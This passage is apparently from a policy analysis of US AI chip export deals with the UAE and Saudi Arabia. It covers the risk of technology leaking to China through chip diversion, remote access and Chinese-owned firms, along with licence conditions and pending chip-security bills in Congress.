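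G42 rejected the claims as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). US officials had debated whether G42 knew that the technology would help China's military. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, favours tighter controls but described G42's involvement as unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025). It nonetheless urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

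Even if the allegation is true, it may not show that American technology reached China. Senate Banking Democrats wrote that G42 had provided "U.S. technology", but press summaries of the Financial Times report don't say where the software came from. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* noted that the UAE may not have broken any laws. Sending software to Huawei would normally have required a US licence if it was subject to US export controls, so the lack of a clear violation suggests that the software may have come from outside the US.

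The intelligence is from 2022, before G42 promised to leave China, removed Huawei's equipment or received Microsoft's investment, so it can't show that those measures failed. It does count against G42's claim that its Chinese partnerships were ordinary commerce.

The alleged transfer also did not involve owning shares in a Chinese company, since G42 was Huawei's customer and partner, not its shareholder. Forcing every Gulf fund to sell its Chinese shares would not have affected that relationship, while removing Huawei's equipment dealt with it directly.

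### Four ways technology could leak

A Gulf buyer could divert American chips to China, rent them to Chinese users over the internet, or help a Chinese-owned company in the region obtain them. Employees and research partners could also carry know-how to China. The missile allegation most closely fits this last route, although it involves software and a company rather than a travelling engineer. The Select Committee's warning about the UCLA scientist concerned the same route. The three chip routes have raised fears about the Gulf, but there is no documented case or specific public allegation of any of them.

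**Diverted chips.** The known smuggling cases point to Southeast Asia. At an April 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chairman Moolenaar highlighted a $2.5 billion case that the Justice Department had announced in March. Prosecutors accused a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro of taking part in a scheme to smuggle AI servers to China while enforcement officers believed the servers were in Southeast Asia. The scheme would be the largest export control violation in US history, according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026). Moolenaar cited estimates that China had illegally obtained between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand chips, but he did not mention a Gulf state.

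The Nvidia investigation also involves Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to two House committees for nearly 12 hours on December 1, 2026, and the committees released the transcript three days later (NPR, *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*, 2026). Lawmakers questioned him about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026) describes Megaspeed as a Singaporean computing firm that has been investigated for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Huang agreed that the United States needs to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The chairmen highlighted six topics from his testimony,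 none of which concerned the Gulf.

This is only modest evidence that Gulf buyers are trustworthy. They have needed US licences for the most advanced chips since 2023, and large shipments began only recently, so until now they had few chips to divert. Smugglers had easier options in Singapore and Malaysia, where most buyers needed no licence. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to those two countries and to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. It added no Gulf states, but the requirement already covered Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

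**Sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad.** A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip at home might try to buy it through a subsidiary in another country. The Trump administration moved to block such sales in June 2026. Moolenaar welcomed the decision, arguing that China's national security laws bind Chinese companies wherever they operate and that a subsidiary should not be able to get chips its parent cannot legally buy (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

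The change matters in the Gulf because Chinese technology companies operate there. Tencent's cloud business, for example, has a licence to serve Saudi government and financial clients, though there is no public evidence that it has sought restricted American chips for that work. The block depends on who owns the buyer, so it doesn't cover G42 or Humain. Aramco's shares in both Humain and the Chinese developer Zhipu don't make Humain a Chinese company.

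The June measure also left a gap for remote access, because a Chinese company can rent computing time from a Gulf data centre without buying a chip. Moolenaar told the April hearing that Chinese companies were already using large data centres in countries such as Malaysia this way. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling similar access.

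In *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026), Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy argues that the Gulf is the next place where the United States is exposed. Companies there are installing the most advanced American chips while maintaining extensive ties with China. Dent warns that Chinese users could gain access to these chips through a contractor or cloud customer, possibly without the operator's knowledge, but she doesn't cite a case of this happening. She mainly recommends requiring operators to verify who owns and controls their customers.

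The Commerce Department addressed remote access in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small fraction of a large AI data centre. The rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

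Before November, a Gulf operator could probably have rented chips to a Chinese customer without breaking US rules, unless its licence forbade it. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The lack of known violations in the Gulf is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies have not used American chips there. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies need a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue.

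## How did the China concern shape the Gulf chip deals?

Fear of leaks to China led the US to attach conditions to the Gulf chip deals but did not stop them. The Trump administration dropped a planned cap on exports and licensed large sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025. In July 2026 it let G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until April 2027. In return it asked mainly for controls over the American chips themselves. No published condition requires a Gulf fund to sell its shares in a Chinese AI company.

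### From a cap to case-by-case deals

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, in its final days. Senate Banking Democrats describe three tiers: countries that could buy unlimited chips, countries with a cap, and "countries of concern" that could buy none. The UAE was in the middle tier, and the rule also restricted sales to Saudi Arabia. A cap limits how many chips a buyer can pass on if other safeguards fail. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies objected that the rule would stifle innovation and growth, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*.

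The Commerce Department rescinded the rule on May 13, 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf. This removed the fixed limit, but the department's new guidance still required its approval for the Gulf deals.

That week, Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with the company, and Amazon and Humain announced plans to invest more than $5 billion in a Saudi "AI zone". The American and Emirati governments also announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. Each gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), so the full campus would need about 2.5 million.

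A preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. American cloud companies were to operate most of the rest. A Chinese user seeking access to most of the campus would therefore have to go through Microsoft or Oracle rather than an Emirati company.

### Leaks abroad and shortages at home

One of two objections from critics in Congress was that China would get hold of the chips. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, warned on the day of the repeal that such arrangements could "siphon advanced U.S. technology to China", as Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* reported. Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" without opposing the deals outright, according to The Cipher Brief.

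Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and six other Senate Democrats (2025) wrote to the commerce and state secretaries that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with Huawei, held joint exercises with China's military and built ties with Chinese military universities. The senators feared that China's armed forces could use Gulf data centres to train models for use against American troops. These ties would give China opportunities to ask for access, but the senators gave no example of a Gulf state granting it.

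The other objection was that the United States would lose computing capacity it needed at home, whether or not the Gulf dealt with China. The senators pointed out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out until the end of 2025 and that American start-ups were already waiting. Commerce did not license the sales to G42 and Humain until November 2025, so those sales can hardly have worsened the shortage the senators described.

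The longer-term version of this objection is more persuasive. In a joint statement, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), seven Democrats argued that America could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it once did for oil. Gulf governments can offer subsidies, cheap energy and quick permits, while American developers struggle to get power and planning approval. Safeguards against smuggling would not prevent this dependence, because the data centres would be in Abu Dhabi even if no chips were diverted.

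### The case for selling

James Hewitt, the administration's national security spokesman, told Axios that American leadership in AI and keeping technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive". Supporters of the deals argued that refusing to sell would be riskier than selling. Gulf buyers have the money and electricity to build data centres anyway. Supporters said that if Washington refused, these buyers would go to Huawei, as G42 once had, and the United States would lose both the sale and the power to set conditions.

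Warner and his colleagues called this argument false. They said that China made fewer chips in total than the deals offered, and that each Chinese chip was inferior to its American equivalent. Their answer is strong for a campus that needs millions of chips, but weaker for a smaller government data centre, which Huawei could plausibly supply. It also depends on China's output staying low.

The administration also argued that large AI systems are hard to smuggle. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach could easily deal with diversion, according to The Cipher Brief. The size of the hardware partly supports his claim. Nvidia sells its GB300 chips in racks of 72, so 35,000 of them would fill fewer than 500 racks, which an inspector could count and compare with a list of what the site should hold.

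Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security agreed that inspections and location tracking could manage the risk of smuggling fairly well. She was more worried about remote access through shell companies, which inspectors would not detect by counting racks.

### What the Gulf promised

Most of the Gulf's pledges concern hardware. Humain has pledged to avoid Chinese AI hardware, which limits what it installs in its own data centres. The pledge does not cover Chinese models, since Humain built its Arabic language model on MiniMax's M3. It also does not bind Aramco's venture fund, which owns the Zhipu shares.

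G42's promises went further and covered Chinese investments as well as hardware, while Alat had offered to divest only if Washington asked.

The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE had promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access to technology". This commitment concerns American technology, and controlled access should cover cloud customers who want to use American chips. The commitment would not stop an Emirati company from using a Chinese model or buying Chinese cloud services, and it did not stop ADIA from buying MiniMax shares eight months later.

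The Saudi government has not made a comparable public break with Chinese suppliers. In January 2026, its data and AI authority described China as an important partner in AI and computing, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

### The November 2025 licences

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuing checks, but did not specify the requirements. Both approvals were small compared with the companies' plans. Earlier that day, Humain had said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

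Krishnamoorthi called the decision "an extraordinary national security mistake" and demanded a briefing, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi* (2025). He said the administration had acted "without guardrails or meaningful concessions", which overstated the case because Commerce had set conditions and G42 had already given up its Huawei equipment. But the department's secrecy made his claim hard to refute. Even Mohammed Soliman, who supports the deals and wrote the Middle East Institute's memo, urged Commerce to publish its requirements, including those meant to stop technology leaking to restricted countries.

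G42 said its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system approved under Commerce guidelines, would govern the chips. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture". This system would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

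Such a system would address remote access, which counting racks cannot, but it was unfinished when Helberg described it. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after a meeting with Emirati officials in late March, the State Department said G42's compliance system was operating but the company and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture.

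### The July 2026 easing

Three months later Washington relaxed the rules for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that took effect on July 10. It moved the country into a more trusted export group and gave selected buyers licence-free access to advanced chips:

- **Emirati government agencies** qualify, but state-owned companies and government contractors do not.
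- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42** qualify until April 6, 2027. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status.
- **Eight American companies**, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, qualify along with their subsidiaries.

Other companies in the UAE still need a licence. Commerce said it would look favourably on applications involving MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. The exemption does not override the separate rules on forbidden uses and users, so G42 still cannot knowingly supply a blacklisted Chinese company.

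Progress on China was only part of the official explanation. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, mainly cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cited the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion. The UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres, which addresses the fear of losing capacity.

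Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Senate Banking Democrats say the later chip decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected the idea, saying the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway, and no authority has found improper conduct. The timing can't show why officials acted, but it gives critics a reason to distrust the administration's judgement that G42 is safe.

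The April deadline gives Washington far more leverage than a promise to avoid Huawei. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. An American majority owner would be directly subject to US law and could face penalties if G42 helped a Chinese customer evade the rules. A sale would not necessarily affect ADIA, Lunate or any other Abu Dhabi investor with Chinese shares.

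The July rule did nothing for Humain, which still needs licences.

### Chinese companies in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has meanwhile expanded its ties with Chinese technology companies. In November 2025, the month Humain received its chip approval, SenseTime's Middle Eastern business agreed to set up an AI centre with King Saud University. In June 2026 the state housing company's innovation arm signed agreements with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance, according to Xinhua. *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms* (Chang, 2026) reported that the agreements covered smart-city technology, among other subjects.

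The trend continued at LEAP, Riyadh's annual technology conference. The journalist Kelsey Warner (2026) reported in *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* that ByteDance and Tencent were among the companies that announced investments in Saudi Arabia. Semafor reported that a senior Saudi official spoke of a "great wave" of scientific innovation from China.

The housing company and the university are separate from Humain, so none of this breaks Humain's pledge. But one company's pledge shows little about what others in the country will do. A Chinese company with Saudi clients might also try to buy computing power from Humain as a local customer. Whether Humain could sell it depends on unpublished licence conditions and, for large amounts, on the remote-access rule of November 2026.

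Aramco, a Zhipu shareholder, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on November 1, 2026. PIF and Aramco had announced the plan a few weeks before Commerce approved the sale of chips to Humain, and Zhipu was already on the Entity List by then. American officials could easily have known that a Zhipu shareholder would soon own much of the buyer. They approved the sale either because Aramco's small venture holding in Zhipu did not trouble them or because they dealt with it in the unpublished conditions.

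Washington will have other chances to raise the issue of Aramco's Zhipu shares. Humain plans 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). At the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to capacity, that would take about 1.5 million chips, more than 40 times the number Commerce authorised in 2025. Washington could make selling the shares a condition of any later licence, and giving them up would hurt Aramco much less than losing the chips.

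The UAE and Qatar have also tied themselves more closely to Washington through diplomacy. On November 15, 2026, they signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Israel and other partners. The accord sets out a "common understanding" of the sensitive technologies behind AI supply chains and the need to protect them, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). It proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security hubs. These terms are a statement of intent and would not require anyone to sell shares or turn away Chinese customers. Al-Monitor did not name Saudi Arabia among the Middle Eastern signatories.

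### Do chips buy loyalty?

Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios in May 2025 that he expected the Gulf states to keep "hedging their bets and not picking a side" between China and the United States. Soliman is more optimistic. He thinks American chips tie the Gulf to American technology as its data centres grow. He told Hancock in November 2026 that the deals with G42 and Humain were based on agreements between governments and would survive the change of leadership at Nvidia.

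Events since 2025 support both men, who are describing different things. G42 has replaced Huawei equipment, accepted American monitoring and discussed American ownership, as Soliman's argument would predict. But ADIA bought its MiniMax shares two months after G42 received its chip licence, and Saudi institutions have kept signing agreements with Huawei. Access to American chips seems to influence what Gulf companies put in their data centres much more than what Gulf states buy or own elsewhere.

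Egan and Georgia Adamson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, would make access depend on checks. Egan accepts that the United States can't deny its technology to the rest of the world, and she sees an advantage in supplying data centres because customers rarely replace them. But she wants operators to find out who their customers really are. She cites TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which made AI chips for a shell company that passed them to Huawei.

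Adamson had visited a data centre in the UAE and found its security robust in many ways. She said many such sites bar Chinese nationals. She worried about whether Commerce had the capacity to keep checking, since Washington is unlikely to get the chips back once it has shipped them. Her position is the most useful of the three for someone deciding on a licence, because it doesn't depend on predicting Gulf loyalty. Acting on it would require inspectors, though, and Egan thought adequate safeguards would be "very difficult but not impossible" to enforce.

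### The chip bills in Congress

Congress has tried to write some of these checks into law. The Select Committee introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, the same week as Trump's Gulf deals. Fear of shortages at home led to another bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate included it in its annual defence bill that October. Negotiators left it out of the final law after Nvidia protested and the White House reportedly opposed it, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025).

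Three bills are now candidates for the 2026 defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their main provisions:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
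- **The MATCH Act** would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and has little bearing on the Gulf.

The Chip Security Act would matter most to Gulf buyers. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 covers chips sent to any foreign country, so it would apply to G42 even while the company needs no licence. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would give an operator time to hide a problem. Location checks, like counting racks, would miss a Chinese customer who uses the chips remotely. The Overwatch Act's provision on foreign data centres is meant to cover such remote use.

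The Nvidia scandal strengthened a campaign that was already well advanced. By July 2026 the Senate's planned amendment to the defence bill included all three measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). After Jensen Huang's downfall in November, Schumer and Moolenaar pressed Congress to put chip controls in the final package. On November 30 Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt software that can track the chips for American audits.

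On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed and that they could release the text within days. As of December 4 the measures were not law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures would probably become law if the final text included them. However, the GAIN AI Act also had the Senate's backing before negotiators dropped it.
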